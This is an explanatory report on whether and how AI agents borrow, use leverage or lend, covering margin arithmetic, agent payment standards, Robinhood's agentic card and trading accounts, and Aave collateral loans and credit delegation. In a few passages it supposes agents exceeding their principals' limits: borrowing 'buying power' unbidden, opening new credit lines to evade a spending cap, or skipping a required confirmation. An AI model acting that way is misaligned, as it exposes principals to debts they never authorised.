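# Should AI agents be allowed to borrow, use leverage or lend?

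## What counts as borrowing, leverage or lending by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as payments or trades, without a person confirming each one. Its principal is the person or company it acts for. Over the past few years, payment firms, brokers and blockchain developers have given agents ways to handle money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) cites a complaint that the inability to hold and move currency was a "huge limiting factor" for agents, and lists attempts to remove it, some on blockchains and some through ordinary card and bank networks. Much of this concerns spending money the principal already has. Credit adds further risks, because an agent that can borrow can lose more than it was given, and one that can lend can lose money if the borrower doesn't repay.

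The word "agent" itself has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", beside Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and its own use of tools. Where money is concerned a narrower test will do: whether a payment or trade can go through with no person approving it. A chatbot that recommends a loan fails that test, and the same model with a brokerage login and permission to trade passes it. The one giving the instructions may also be software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so one AI agent can work for another. The principal is the person or company at the end of that chain. (Lawyers use "agent" for anyone with authority to bind someone else, which is a separate idea.)

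### Prepaid money and credit

A prepaid balance is money set aside in advance, and the AI agent cannot spend more than that amount. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from the payments company Ant International that AI agents can use to move money under set permissions. If such an account holds only deposits and allows no overdraft, an AI agent can lose no more than the money in it.

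Credit is money or goods received now in exchange for a promise to pay later. Regulation Z, a US federal rule on consumer lending (eCFR), defines it in much the same way, as "the right to defer payment of debt" or to take on debt and defer paying it. Whether a product counts as credit depends on when payment is due, and its name is a poor guide. When the business-banking company Mercury gave AI agents their own payment cards, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) compared them to the corporate card a new employee gets. But a card can draw on a deposit or on a credit line, and only the credit line leaves the principal in debt after a purchase. An AI agent that runs up a cloud-computing bill payable at the end of the month is also using credit, even though such a bill isn't usually called a loan.

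### Five arrangements

Who owes the debt, and what can the lender take if nobody pays? The answers separate five arrangements.

| What the AI agent does | Who owes the debt | What secures it |
|---|---|---|
| Spends on the principal's credit card | The principal, to the card issuer | Usually nothing beyond the principal's promise |
| Trades on margin in the principal's brokerage account | The principal, to the broker | The contents of the account |
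| Borrows against collateral | The principal under an ordinary loan contract; on a blockchain, often just an address with no name attached | The posted assets |
| Borrows unsecured, on its own record | The AI agent in name; in law perhaps its principal, perhaps nobody | Nothing that a lender can seize |
| Lends | The outside borrower, to whoever supplied the funds | Whatever the loan terms require |

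Debt on a card or margin account belongs to the principal from the start, whether a person or an AI agent made the transaction. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts, written by staff of the US securities regulator, explains that customers with a cash account must pay in full for every purchase, while in a margin account the broker lends part of the price and holds the account as collateral. It also warns that some brokerage applications make the margin account the default. A principal could therefore connect an agent to a margin account without intending to let it borrow.

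Collateral is an asset that the lender may take if the borrower does not pay. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes lending pools in which software can deposit assets, borrow against them and repay. These loans are over-collateralized, meaning that the collateral must be worth more than the loan, so there is little need to know who or what is borrowing. Under credit delegation, one party posts the collateral and lets another borrow against it, and can lose that collateral through the borrower's mistakes.

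Borrowing on an AI agent's own record is the most speculative of the five. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that a newly created AI agent has no assets and so, under traditional lending, no credit. It proposes that the agent stake its reputation "as collateral", which would be damaged if the agent defaulted. The threat of that damage may deter default, but the loan is better described as unsecured, because a lender can sell a seized house or token to recover money and can't do the same with a ruined reputation.

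When an AI agent lends its principal's money, the principal bears the risk that the borrower won't repay. The errors that matter are then misjudging the borrower's credit and mispricing the collateral.

### One balance sheet

A single account can illustrate the remaining terms. The first two columns below come from the SEC bulletin's example, in which a customer buys $16,000 of securities with $8,000 of their own money and $8,000 borrowed from the broker, and the price then falls by a quarter. The last column extends the example to a much larger fall, so sudden that the broker cannot sell on the way down.

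| | At purchase | After a fall to $12,000 | After a fall to $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | $16,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Debt | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Equity | $8,000 | $4,000 | −$2,000 |
| Leverage | 2× | 3× | no longer meaningful |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 50% | 67% | 133% |

Equity is what the account holds minus what it owes. Leverage is exposure, here the value of the securities, divided by equity. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is debt divided by the value of the collateral. In the second column, leverage rose from 2× to 3× without any new borrowing. An instruction to open positions at no more than 2× therefore does not keep the account within that limit.

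Margin is the equity that a trader must hold against a position. Initial margin is required to open the position, and maintenance margin is required to keep it open. When borrowed money pays for an asset and that asset is the only collateral, margin, loan-to-value ratio (LTV) and leverage are three ways to express the same relationship between the loan and the asset's value. Geanakoplos's *Managing the Leverage Cycle* gives the example of a $100 house bought with an $80 loan, where the margin is 20 percent, the LTV is 80 percent and the leverage is 5. If leverage is L, margin is 1/L and LTV is 1 − 1/L.

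Loans with the same LTV on the day they are made can leave borrowers with quite different leverage, depending on how they use the money. Suppose an AI agent posts $10,000 of tokens and borrows $5,000 against them, an LTV of 50 percent. If it keeps the $5,000 in dollars, its exposure to the token is still 1× its equity. If it buys more of the token, its exposure rises to 1.5×. If it spends the money on data that it uses up, it has $5,000 of equity and $10,000 of tokens, so its exposure is 2×.

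Liquidation is the forced sale of the collateral or position when equity falls below the required level. At $12,000 the account in the table has $4,000 of equity. A broker with a 25 percent maintenance margin requires $3,000 and does nothing. A broker with a 40 percent maintenance margin requires $4,800 and may issue a margin call, a demand for the missing $800. If the customer does not pay, the broker has to sell $2,000 of securities to meet the requirement, because the proceeds repay debt and leave equity at $4,000, which is 40 percent of $10,000. In general, with debt D and maintenance margin m, equity falls below the required level when the account's value drops below D/(1 − m), which is $10,667 for the first broker and $13,333 for the second.

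Most margin agreements don't require the broker to make a margin call. According to SEC staff, the broker may sell a customer's securities without notice, choose which ones to sell, and sell them before the deadline even after offering the customer time to pay. An AI agent that watches the market around the clock can respond to a margin call faster than a person could, but this doesn't oblige the broker to make one.

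In the last column, the broker sells everything, collects $6,000 and is still owed $2,000. Recourse is the lender's right to claim that remainder from the principal. Retail margin loans include recourse, so the customer here would lose the original $8,000 and owe another $2,000 plus interest. Without recourse, the lender absorbs the shortfall. Geanakoplos compares a no-recourse loan to a put option, which is a right to sell at a fixed price. The owner of the $100 house can hand it over to the lender and lose at most the $20 down payment, even if the house becomes worthless and the lender loses $80. Recourse therefore determines whether a principal can lose more than the money placed under an AI agent's control.

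### The levered return

Let L be leverage, r the asset's return over some period and i the interest rate on the debt over the same period. For each dollar of equity the account holds L dollars of the asset and owes L − 1 dollars. The asset earns L·r, the debt costs (L − 1)·i, and the return on equity is the difference:

**L·r − (L − 1)·i**

Thomas (2025), in *A 4% withdrawal rate for retirement spending*, uses the same expression to study borrowing by retirees. He reports that the cheapest US retail margin loans in mid-2025 cost about 0.9 to 1 percentage point more than the federal funds rate, the overnight rate between banks. The table below assumes a round 5 percent for i, a one-year holding period and $10,000 of starting equity.

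| Leverage | Position | Debt | Interest | Asset up 10% | Asset down 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | +$1,000 (+10%) | −$1,000 (−10%) |
| 2× | $20,000 | $10,000 | $500 | +$1,500 (+15%) | −$2,500 (−25%) |
| 5× | $50,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 | +$3,000 (+30%) | −$7,000 (−70%) |

Interest makes the losses in the table larger than the gains for the same price move. At 5×, the asset must rise 4 percent in the year to cover the interest, and a fall of 16 percent wipes out the equity. Over a day, interest hardly matters (about $5.50 on the $40,000), and the 5× position gains or loses close to half its equity on a 10 percent move. US rules limit ordinary stock purchases to about 2× initially, so the leverage in the bottom row is available mainly in derivatives and crypto markets.

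A borrower who leaves interest out of the calculation will take on too much leverage. Thomas used US stock returns since 1871 to find the leverage that would best sustain a retiree's spending. For an all-stock portfolio, it was 2.48× if borrowing was free and 1.65× if the loan charged the three-month Treasury bill rate. Even with free borrowing, the best leverage is limited, because leverage of L multiplies the average return by L but the variance of returns by L².

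The formula also assumes that the position stays open until the end of the period. Suppose the 5× account has a maintenance margin of 10 percent, and the asset drops 12 percent in the first week, then recovers and finishes the year up 10 percent. The formula gives a gain of $3,000. But the lender sells the position once its value falls to about $44,400. The account keeps about $4,400 of its $10,000 and misses the recovery, so an AI agent that correctly predicted the year-end price would still have lost more than half its principal's money.

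### Leverage without a visible loan

An AI agent can use leverage without a lender. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, distinguishes two kinds of leverage in *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025). Financial leverage comes from borrowing, and synthetic leverage comes from derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset.

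Options are a familiar example of leverage. The SEC's *Leveraged Investing Strategies* compares two ways to bet on a stock at $68. One hundred shares cost $6,800. A call option, the right to buy those hundred shares at $70 until a set date, costs $220. If the stock reaches $80 within two weeks, the shares return 18 percent and the option 364 percent. If the stock is at $65 on the option's last day, the shareholder is down about 4 percent and the option buyer has lost the full $220. Selling options is far more dangerous. Someone who sells a call without owning the stock must deliver it at the agreed price however high the market goes, so the potential loss has no upper limit.

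In crypto markets, the most important form of leverage is the perpetual future, a leveraged contract that follows an asset's price and has no expiry date. An ordinary future's price converges on the asset's price because the contract ends on a known day. *Perpetual Futures Pricing* (2023) explains that a perpetual's price is kept close to the asset's by a periodic funding payment between buyers and sellers, typically made every eight hours. The payment depends on the gap between the two prices plus an interest component. A trader who puts up $10,000 for a $50,000 position has not taken out a loan, but each 1 percent move in the price still changes the account by $500. Funding replaces the cost of borrowing. *FineFT* (2025), a study of automated futures trading, computes funding on the value of the position, which makes the cost term roughly the leverage, L, times the funding rate. When the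 rate is negative, the buyer receives the payment. Liquidation works much as before. Once the trader's balance, including paper gains and losses, falls to the maintenance margin, the exchange closes the positions.

A rule that an AI agent may never borrow would therefore leave most of these routes open. Even an account with no credit can buy shares in a leveraged fund, which borrows or holds derivatives to aim for, say, twice an index's daily return. The buyer can generally lose only the amount invested. Counting derivatives contracts can also overstate exposure, because firms use them to hedge. For example, an AI agent that holds $10,000 of a token and sells $10,000 of perpetual futures on it has cancelled most of its exposure. The useful measure is net exposure relative to equity, however the exposure arose.

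### Carrying out a borrowing decision and making one

Two AI agents can take out identical loans but have very different amounts of discretion. *Six in ten Aussies open to AI agents applying for credit* (Martin, 2026) reports research from the credit bureau Experian, which found that 59 percent of Australians who use credit would be willing to have an AI agent apply for a card or loan for them. If the customer has already chosen the loan and its size, the agent is filling in forms, and though it may do that badly, a person still chose the debt.

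*Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) simulates a market with fifteen borrowers run by three small language models. Each borrower starts with tokens, some cash, an existing debt and a general mandate that is opportunistic, neutral or protective of capital. In each of 15 rounds, a borrower can "lever up" by borrowing dollar stablecoins to buy more tokens and adding those to its collateral, or "delever" by selling tokens and repaying debt. The experimenter sets the mandate and the opening position, and from then on only the models decide how the debt changes.

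The same distinction between advising and deciding applies to lending. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks where AI tools score borrowers and draft loan memos before bankers see the request. As long as a banker actually weighs the memo, the tool is advising. Full delegation was still rare in finance in 2024. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a survey from that year by UK regulators in which 55 percent of reported AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

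A workable test of whether the AI agent decided to borrow is whether a different output from the model, given the same instruction from the principal, could have produced a different debt. "Borrow $8,000 and buy this fund" leaves the agent almost no choice about the debt. "Grow this account" leaves the decision entirely to the agent, and "grow this account, never above 2×" lets it decide everything below the cap. Borrowing is easy to miss in a margin account because the principal signs one agreement at the start and there is no loan application after that. If the account holds $10,000 in cash and the agent places an order for $14,000 of stock, it has decided to borrow $4,000, and only the size of the order shows it.

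## Which payment and brokerage services let agents use credit?

When an AI agent makes everyday purchases on credit, the lender is usually the bank that issued the principal's existing credit card. Brokers have been slower to let agents use credit, although at least one now lets them trade futures. To see where credit enters, suppose a principal asks an AI agent to buy a $60 market report from an online seller.

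### AP2 and the signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for purchases that an agent makes on its principal's behalf. It defines the messages that the agent, the seller and the payment companies exchange to show what the principal authorised. It does not hold or lend money. Version 0.1 supports "pull" payments, in which the seller collects from the buyer's credit or debit card. Support for bank transfers and e-wallets is planned for later versions.

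In the $60 example, the agent finds the report and asks the seller to prepare a cart. The seller signs the cart, which commits it to deliver. A "credentials provider", such as a digital wallet, supplies a payment method without showing the agent the card number. The principal reviews and approves the final cart on a trusted screen. The seller or its payment processor then sends the transaction through the card network to the issuer (the bank that gave the principal the card), which approves or declines it. Any party can demand an extra check, which the principal has to complete personally, for example in a banking app.

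The issuer extends credit when it approves a credit card payment. It pays for the report, and the principal owes it $60. With a debit card, the same messages take $60 out of a deposit.

Three signed documents, called mandates, record who agreed to what:

- The **Cart Mandate** covers purchases where the principal is present. The seller generates it and the principal signs it, typically with a key stored in the hardware of a phone or computer. It fixes the goods, the price, the currency, the delivery address and the single payment method, so it proves that this person approved this exact purchase.
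- The **Intent Mandate** covers purchases in the principal's absence, such as "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The agent drafts it and the principal signs. It can list the permitted products and payment methods, an expiry time, and the agent's own restatement of the request. It proves that the principal gave the agent authority within those terms.
- The **Payment Mandate** goes to the card network and the issuer. It shows that an AI agent took part and whether a person was present.

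The Intent Mandate matters most for credit, because it lets an agent add to a card balance while nobody is watching. The software didn't support it at first. The version 0.1 roadmap covers only purchases made with the principal present and schedules support for purchases made in the principal's absence for later. The agent's restatement of the request helps catch misunderstandings, but only if the principal reads it before signing. For example, a principal who asked for one report could see that the agent had understood "a subscription".

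The mandates also do little to control total debt. Each one describes a single purchase or task, and the listed contents don't include a running balance. If a principal signed ten mandates for up to $1,000 each, an agent could run up $10,000 on the card while obeying all of them. Only the card's credit limit would prevent this. The issuer always learns that an agent was involved, but it sees details of the cart or instructions only if the principal consents and the network's contracts call for it. It therefore lends mostly on what it knows about the cardholder.

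### x402 and payment from funds in hand

x402 is a payment standard that Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, introduced in 2025. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", one of the numbered replies that a web server can send to a browser. The web's designers reserved the code in the 1990s and websites hardly used it.

To buy the report this way, the agent sends an ordinary web request for the file. The server replies with code 402 and a set of terms: the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain to use and the address to pay. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation to transfer 60 stablecoins, each meant to keep the value of a dollar, and the agent resends the request with the signature. The server, or a service working for it, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and delivers the file. The agent needs no account with the seller, and the exchange can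 finish in seconds.

No lender is involved in this sequence. A stablecoin transfer cannot take a wallet below zero, so an agent with 59 stablecoins can't buy a $60 report. The wallet works as a prepaid balance, which caps the loss. However, the principal has less protection than with a card, because there is no card issuer to reverse a disputed charge after the transfer is complete.

Coinbase aimed x402 at very small payments, such as a cent or less for one call to a data service. Cards suit these payments badly because a processor's fixed fee of some tens of cents would be many times the price. An agent stuck in a loop could still spend $10,000 on a million one-cent calls, but a prepaid wallet limits its spending to the wallet's balance.

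Credit can still be involved on either side of the transaction. The agent may have borrowed the stablecoins beforehand, for instance from a lending program on a blockchain. Or a seller might let charges for calls accumulate and collect once a day, which amounts to lending to the buyer for up to a day. The two standards can also be used together. In a sample purchase on the AP2 site, the principal approves the cart and x402 makes the payment, so a signed mandate doesn't mean that credit was involved.

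### Cards for agents

Most card schemes for agents let the agent spend on the principal's existing credit line, usually through a token. This is a substitute card number that the network can restrict or cancel without affecting the real one. Visa and Mastercard both announced agent programmes built on such tokens in 2025, and AP2 also allows for networks to issue special tokens for agent transactions. The card issuer remains the lender, and the principal repays it on the card's normal terms.

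On 27 May 2026 the US retail broker Robinhood launched an Agentic Credit Card, a virtual card that an outside AI agent can use for purchases (Robinhood, 2026). The customer sets a spending limit that the agent cannot change and chooses whether to approve each purchase. By default the agent has no access to the customer's main card number. At launch the card was open only to people who already had a Robinhood Gold Card. Coastal Community Bank, which issues the Gold Card under a licence from Visa, had therefore approved a person before any agent could spend.

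According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* help page, the agent can fetch the virtual card's details, spending history and settings. Robinhood's connection does not browse the web, so the agent uses its own tools to find the market report and enter the card details at the seller's checkout. If the purchase doesn't need manual approval, the principal owes the $60 as soon as the agent does so.

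Robinhood lets users set a monthly limit, which controls how fast an agent can borrow. The total debt depends on the principal's repayments and on the credit line that the bank has granted. If the limit is $500 a month and the agent spends all of it, a principal who pays the card in full each month never owes more than about a month or two of spending. One who pays nothing for four months owes $2,000 plus interest and fees.

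A company can make the same arrangement for an agent that buys on its behalf, as with Mercury's cards. If an agent paid for the report from Ant International's business account, its principal would take on no debt unless the account had an overdraft or a credit line.

### Robinhood's agentic trading accounts

Robinhood launched Agentic Trading on the same day as the card. Customers open a separate account, deposit money into it and connect an AI agent, which can place trades only in that account. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use other software. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says an outside agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including those it can't trade in.

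At first, Robinhood let agents place only long stock orders, according to its *Trading with your agent*. A long order buys shares, or sells shares that the account already holds. This excluded short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must later buy them back at whatever price, and so removed one route to unlimited losses. If the account held only the customer's own cash, the customer could lose the whole deposit but no more. Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* answered yes to the question "Can you lose it all".

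The Information reported that Robinhood let agents trade options soon after the launch and planned to add crypto. Both are now available, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns referral fees from some of the firms it covers. Agents still cannot place multi-leg options orders, which combine several contracts in one trade. They also cannot stake, lend or transfer crypto, so they cannot move tokens out of the account to post as collateral elsewhere.

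Options changed the risk more than crypto did, because they give an agent leverage without a loan. An agent that puts the whole account into call options can lose everything in a week, even if the stock barely moves, though it still can't lose more than was deposited.

On 29 September 2026 Robinhood (2026) said that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) described these uses as transactions, which overstates the activity because the tools also fetch quotes, check positions and simulate orders. The figure is equivalent to about 200 tool calls per account per day, most of which may not involve a trade. Finder gives a later count of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading volume. That is roughly $8,000 per customer,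 but average balances could be much smaller because volume includes the same money each time it is traded.

The September announcement also introduced Robinhood Agents, which run inside the company's app and need no technical setup. Roberts put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers. Users choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, give it instructions in plain English and can limit how much it trades at a time. By default, users must approve each trade, but they can turn this setting off and let the agent trade alone. A planned feature called Loops will let the agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

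Outside agents had weaker protection. Robinhood said at launch that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", and warned on its help page that an agent told to act without approval could trade without confirmation. Finder reports that approvals for outside agents are still rolling out and that some customers lack them. We can therefore infer little from the default about the 150,000 accounts that customers had opened by September, because those customers had connected their own agents.

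Even a strict per-trade limit is only a partial control, because an agent with a $500 limit can place twenty $500 orders and commit $10,000. This is harmless to the lender in a cash account, where the orders stop when the cash runs out, but in a margin account the agent could keep placing orders with borrowed money.

### Margin and perpetual futures at Robinhood

Robinhood's public documents rule out perpetual futures for its agents at present, and leave margin unresolved.

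In September, Robinhood announced perpetual futures for eligible US customers. 卜's article *睡着觉也能炒股？*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the planned maximum leverage as 10× on bitcoin and ether and 3× on six other tokens. At 10×, a 10 percent fall wipes out the trader's equity. But Finder lists futures among the products that Robinhood's agents cannot yet trade. The company said in May that futures for agents were "coming soon", so an update could remove this limit.

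Robinhood describes an agentic account as a type of self-directed individual investing account. Its *Multiple investing accounts FAQ* allows a customer up to ten such accounts, only one of which can be a margin account. A customer who already has a margin account must therefore keep the agentic account as a cash account, unless they convert the existing one to cash. For everyone else, this rule doesn't prevent the agentic account from being the margin account.

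Borrowing would still need a further step. A Robinhood margin account lets a customer trade with the proceeds of a sale before it settles, but margin investing, the actual loan, is an extra feature for eligible customers. Robinhood's *What's margin investing?* says that access isn't automatic and that customers must apply, so a principal is unlikely to get a margin loan by accident when opening an agentic account. Robinhood doesn't say on its public pages about agentic trading whether it accepts margin investing applications for that account.

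Robinhood's contracts also don't make clear whether agents can use credit. Its *Disclosure Library* includes a margin agreement from July 2026, a disclosure on intraday margin and another on perpetual futures, but lists no separate agreement for agentic accounts. *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for Robinhood's in-app agents, warns about options and crypto but not margin.

Robinhood had at least considered allowing margin in agentic accounts. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release document for employees testing the in-app agent, has a section that begins "If you open your agentic account as a margin (including limited margin) account". It warns that losses could then exceed the initial investment. The agreement doesn't give any customer the right to use margin, and Robinhood reserved the right to change every feature before release.

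If Robinhood does allow it, the separate account would no longer limit the customer's loss to the deposit, because the customer would owe any shortfall after a sudden fall in price. Robinhood also announced intraday margin of up to 4× in September, according to 卜, but again did not say that agents could use it. At 4×, a $5,000 deposit supports a $20,000 position, and a 25 percent fall erases the deposit.

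An agent could also borrow without being told to. Its tools show "buying power", which for customers with margin investing includes money Robinhood is willing to lend them. An agent that treats buying power as its budget would borrow if it tried to invest the full amount. The customer could prevent this by keeping a cash account, which is safer than relying on the agent to distinguish the customer's own money from available credit.

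A smaller form of credit may already be available in agentic accounts. Robinhood's Instant Deposits let customers trade with money from a bank transfer before it arrives, up to a limit shared across all of a customer's self-directed individual accounts. If the agentic account is one of these, an agent could invest a deposit that later fails to clear. The advance lasts only days, but if the deposit failed after the investment lost value, the customer would owe Robinhood money.

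Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for everything the agent does, although Roberts considers it unclear who would be legally liable. Finder reports that House Democrats wrote to the SEC's chair in June 2026 asking how the agency oversees agentic trading.

### Brokers that go further

Other firms already let customers connect agents. Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase. The broker Webull is more relevant to leverage. According to Finder, it lets agents trade futures and event contracts, and the service is open to all its US clients. A futures trader posts a fraction of the contract's value as margin but gains or loses on the full value. If $5,000 of margin supports a $50,000 contract, a 12 percent fall costs $6,000, and the trader owes the extra $1,000. A mainstream US broker already gives agents access to leverage that can cost a principal more than the deposit, though Robinhood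 holds back.

### Agents that apply for a loan

All the services so far rely on credit that a person or company arranged beforehand. An agent could also apply for new credit in its principal's name. Experian found that 59 percent of Australian credit users said they would allow this, but stated interest usually exceeds actual use. Experian also has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells credit data and decision tools to the lenders who would receive these applications.

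The finding is also weak evidence of willingness to let an agent choose the debt. An agent that could accept an offer would be far more powerful than one that only fills in the application, because it could get around its spending limits by opening new credit lines. For example, a principal might cap the agent's card at $500 a month, but the agent could then get a second card with a $10,000 limit that the cap doesn't cover.

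### The services compared

The table gives the position for each service when an agent acts without approval of each transaction.

| Service | Source of funds | Credit available | Limit | Who enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 with a credit card | The card issuer | Yes, the principal's credit line | The terms of each mandate, and the card's credit limit | The issuer for the credit limit; the parties to the sale check the mandates |
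| x402 | Stablecoins in the agent's wallet | None in the standard payment | The wallet balance | The token's program on the blockchain |
| Robinhood Agentic Credit Card | Coastal Community Bank | Yes, through the principal's Gold Card | A limit that the principal sets, within the card's credit line | Robinhood and the bank |
| Robinhood agentic trading account | The principal's deposit | No futures; public terms leave margin unresolved | The account's buying power, plus any cap on trade size | Robinhood |
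| Webull with a connected agent | The principal's deposit, used as margin for futures | Leverage through futures | Margin requirements | Webull and the futures clearing house |
| Ant International's account for agents | The business's account balance | None, unless the account has an overdraft or credit line | Permissions that the business sets | Ant International |

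## How does an agent borrow against collateral on a blockchain?

An AI agent can borrow on a public blockchain without approval from a bank or broker. It usually borrows from a lending pool, which is a smart contract (a program that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules) where many people have deposited tokens. DefiLlama's *Lending on Base* (2026) counted about $3.1 billion locked in lending programs on Base, one of many blockchains, on 5 December 2026. Morpho held $2.6 billion of this and Aave $369 million. The totals don't show how much AI agents have borrowed, because it isn't possible to tell from an address alone whether a person or software controls it.

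### A loan from a pool

Suppose an AI agent holds $10,000 of ether, the main token of the Ethereum blockchain, and wants $6,000 to spend without selling it.

1. The agent deposits the ether in the pool as collateral.
2. It borrows $6,000 of stablecoins that other people have deposited.
3. Interest accrues on the debt. Pool rates usually float, and they can move quickly: a sample screen on Aave's page for agents shows a deposit rate that ranged from about 3 to 10 percent within a week.
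4. The contract takes the price of ether from a price oracle, a data feed, because a program on a blockchain has no direct access to market prices.
5. If the collateral no longer covers the debt by a set margin, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying part of the debt and taking collateral in return.

The health factor shows how close a loan is to liquidation. Aave's *Health Factor* defines it as:

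**Health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt**

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that the debt may reach before others can liquidate the loan. Aave's governance sets it separately for each asset. With a threshold of 80 percent, the agent's health factor is $10,000 × 0.8 ÷ $6,000, or 1.33. If ether falls 25 percent, the collateral is worth $7,500 and the health factor is exactly 1. Any further price drop or interest then opens the loan to liquidation. When the debt is in dollars, a loan with health factor h can withstand a price fall of 1 − 1/h, which is 33 percent at a health factor of 1.5 and 9 percent at 1.1.

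If ether falls 26 percent, the agent has $7,400 of collateral and a health factor of 0.99. Under Aave's rules, a liquidator may repay up to half the debt while the health factor is above 0.95 and both the collateral and the debt are worth at least $2,000. The liquidator pays $3,000 and receives ether worth $3,000 plus a bonus. If the bonus is 5 percent, the agent is left with $4,250 of collateral and $3,000 of debt. Its equity has dropped from $4,000 to $1,250. The fall in price caused $2,600 of that loss, and the bonus caused $150. If ether had fallen 29 percent before anyone acted, the health factor would have been below 0.95 and a liquidator could have repaid the whole debt.

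If ether suddenly fell more than 40 percent, the pool's depositors would bear the shortfall, because the contract has no recourse to the borrower.

The contract doesn't make margin calls either. Aave describes liquidation as a race between custom-written bots that watch prices and positions, so an agent that checks its loan once an hour can be liquidated between checks if the price falls far enough. Liquidators may sell the ether they receive, which can push the price down further if many borrowers have posted ether as collateral.

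### Who signs the transaction

Aave offers tools that let an AI model compare rates, simulate a loan and prepare the transaction, but a wallet has to sign the transaction to complete the loan. If a person operates the wallet, that person confirms every loan. Aave also suggests connecting the tools to MetaMask's Agent Wallet, which signs "according to your wallet settings", so those settings determine whether a person reviews the loan.

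MetaMask's *Lend and borrow with Aave V3* tells the agent to preview the health factor and confirm with the user before borrowing, but a model could fail to follow that instruction. The wallet's Guard Mode is a firmer control because it requires two-factor approval for transactions with contracts outside an approved list. Once the user adds Aave's pool to that list, however, the list doesn't limit how much the agent can borrow.

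### Building leverage by borrowing repeatedly

Every loan from a pool is smaller than its collateral, but an agent can still reach high leverage by using the borrowed stablecoins to buy more ether, depositing it and borrowing again. In the table, the agent starts with $10,000 of its own ether, and the pool lends up to 70 percent of the collateral's value, with a liquidation threshold of 80 percent. The table leaves out interest and trading costs.

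| Loans taken | Collateral | Debt | Leverage | Price fall that brings the health factor to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $0 | 1× | None |
| 1 | $17,000 | $7,000 | 1.7× | 49% |
| 2 | $21,900 | $11,900 | 2.2× | 32% |
| 3 | $25,330 | $15,330 | 2.5× | 24% |
| 4 | $27,731 | $17,731 | 2.8× | 20% |
| Limit | $33,333 | $23,333 | 3.3× | 12.5% |

Each deposit is 70 percent of the one before, so the total collateral approaches $10,000 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …), which equals $10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.7). The highest possible leverage is therefore 1/(1 − LTV), which is 2× when the pool lends 50 percent of the collateral's value, 3.3× at 70 percent and 5× at 80 percent.

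The pool's collateral rule protects its depositors much more than the borrower, who at the limit in the table loses about $4,200 of the original $10,000 before liquidation begins. A minimum health factor that applies after each loan would work better than a cap on the size of each loan, which would be as easy to get around as Robinhood's per-trade limit. With a minimum of 1.5, leverage in this example could not exceed about 2.1×.

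### Borrowing against someone else's collateral

An AI agent with nothing to deposit can borrow through credit delegation. Aave's *Credit Delegation* describes how this works. A delegator, who might be the agent's principal, deposits collateral and approves the agent's address to borrow up to a set amount of a particular token. The agent then requests a loan and names the delegator's account as the one to charge. The agent's wallet receives the tokens, and the delegator's account takes on the debt, which anyone may repay.

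The contract rejects a loan that exceeds the approved amount or would push the delegator's health factor below the liquidation level. It doesn't control what the agent does with the money.

The approved amount limits what the agent can draw, but the delegator can lose more than that. For example, a delegator might have $10,000 of ether in the pool and already owe $5,500 on their own loans. Their health factor is 1.45, so ether can fall 31 percent before liquidation. If the agent borrows another $500, ether can fall only 25 percent. A 27 percent fall would then trigger a liquidation that the delegator would otherwise have avoided, and the liquidator could take far more than $500 of ether.

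The open-source tool agent-credit, which launched on 9 February 2026 according to Product Hunt's *Agent Credit* (2026), applies this to AI agents. Its documentation is on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. According to that documentation, ClawHub's *Agent Credit*, the principal deposits collateral from their main wallet, approves an amount for the agent's separate wallet to borrow, and saves that wallet's private key in a file on the agent's computer. One suggested use is to have the agent borrow $100 in stablecoins every week to buy ether, which steadily adds leverage to the principal's account.

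Before each loan, the tool's scripts check that the approved amount is large enough, that the health factor is above 1.5 and that the loan is no more than 1,000 USDC, a dollar stablecoin. The principal can change both limits. According to the documentation, the scripts check what the health factor would be after the loan. An automated review in ClawHub's *Agent Credit* (2026) found that they check only the current health factor, and that the loan cap applies only to loans in the token the principal set it in.

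These gaps can let a risky loan through. Suppose the principal has $10,000 of collateral with an 80 percent liquidation threshold and owes $5,000, for a health factor of 1.6. The agent asks to borrow $2,000 of a second stablecoin that the principal has also approved. The loan passes the health check because the health factor before the loan is above the 1.5 minimum, and it avoids the cap because the cap applies only to USDC. The loan lowers the health factor to 1.14, and a 12.5 percent fall in the collateral's price would then bring the account to the edge of liquidation.

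| Limit | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|
| Total the agent may draw of each token | Aave's contract |
| Health factor of at least 1 after the loan | Aave's contract |
| Health factor above 1.5 | The agent's script, before the loan only |
| At most 1,000 USDC per loan | The agent's script, for USDC only |
| What the agent does with the money | Nothing in the tool or the contract |

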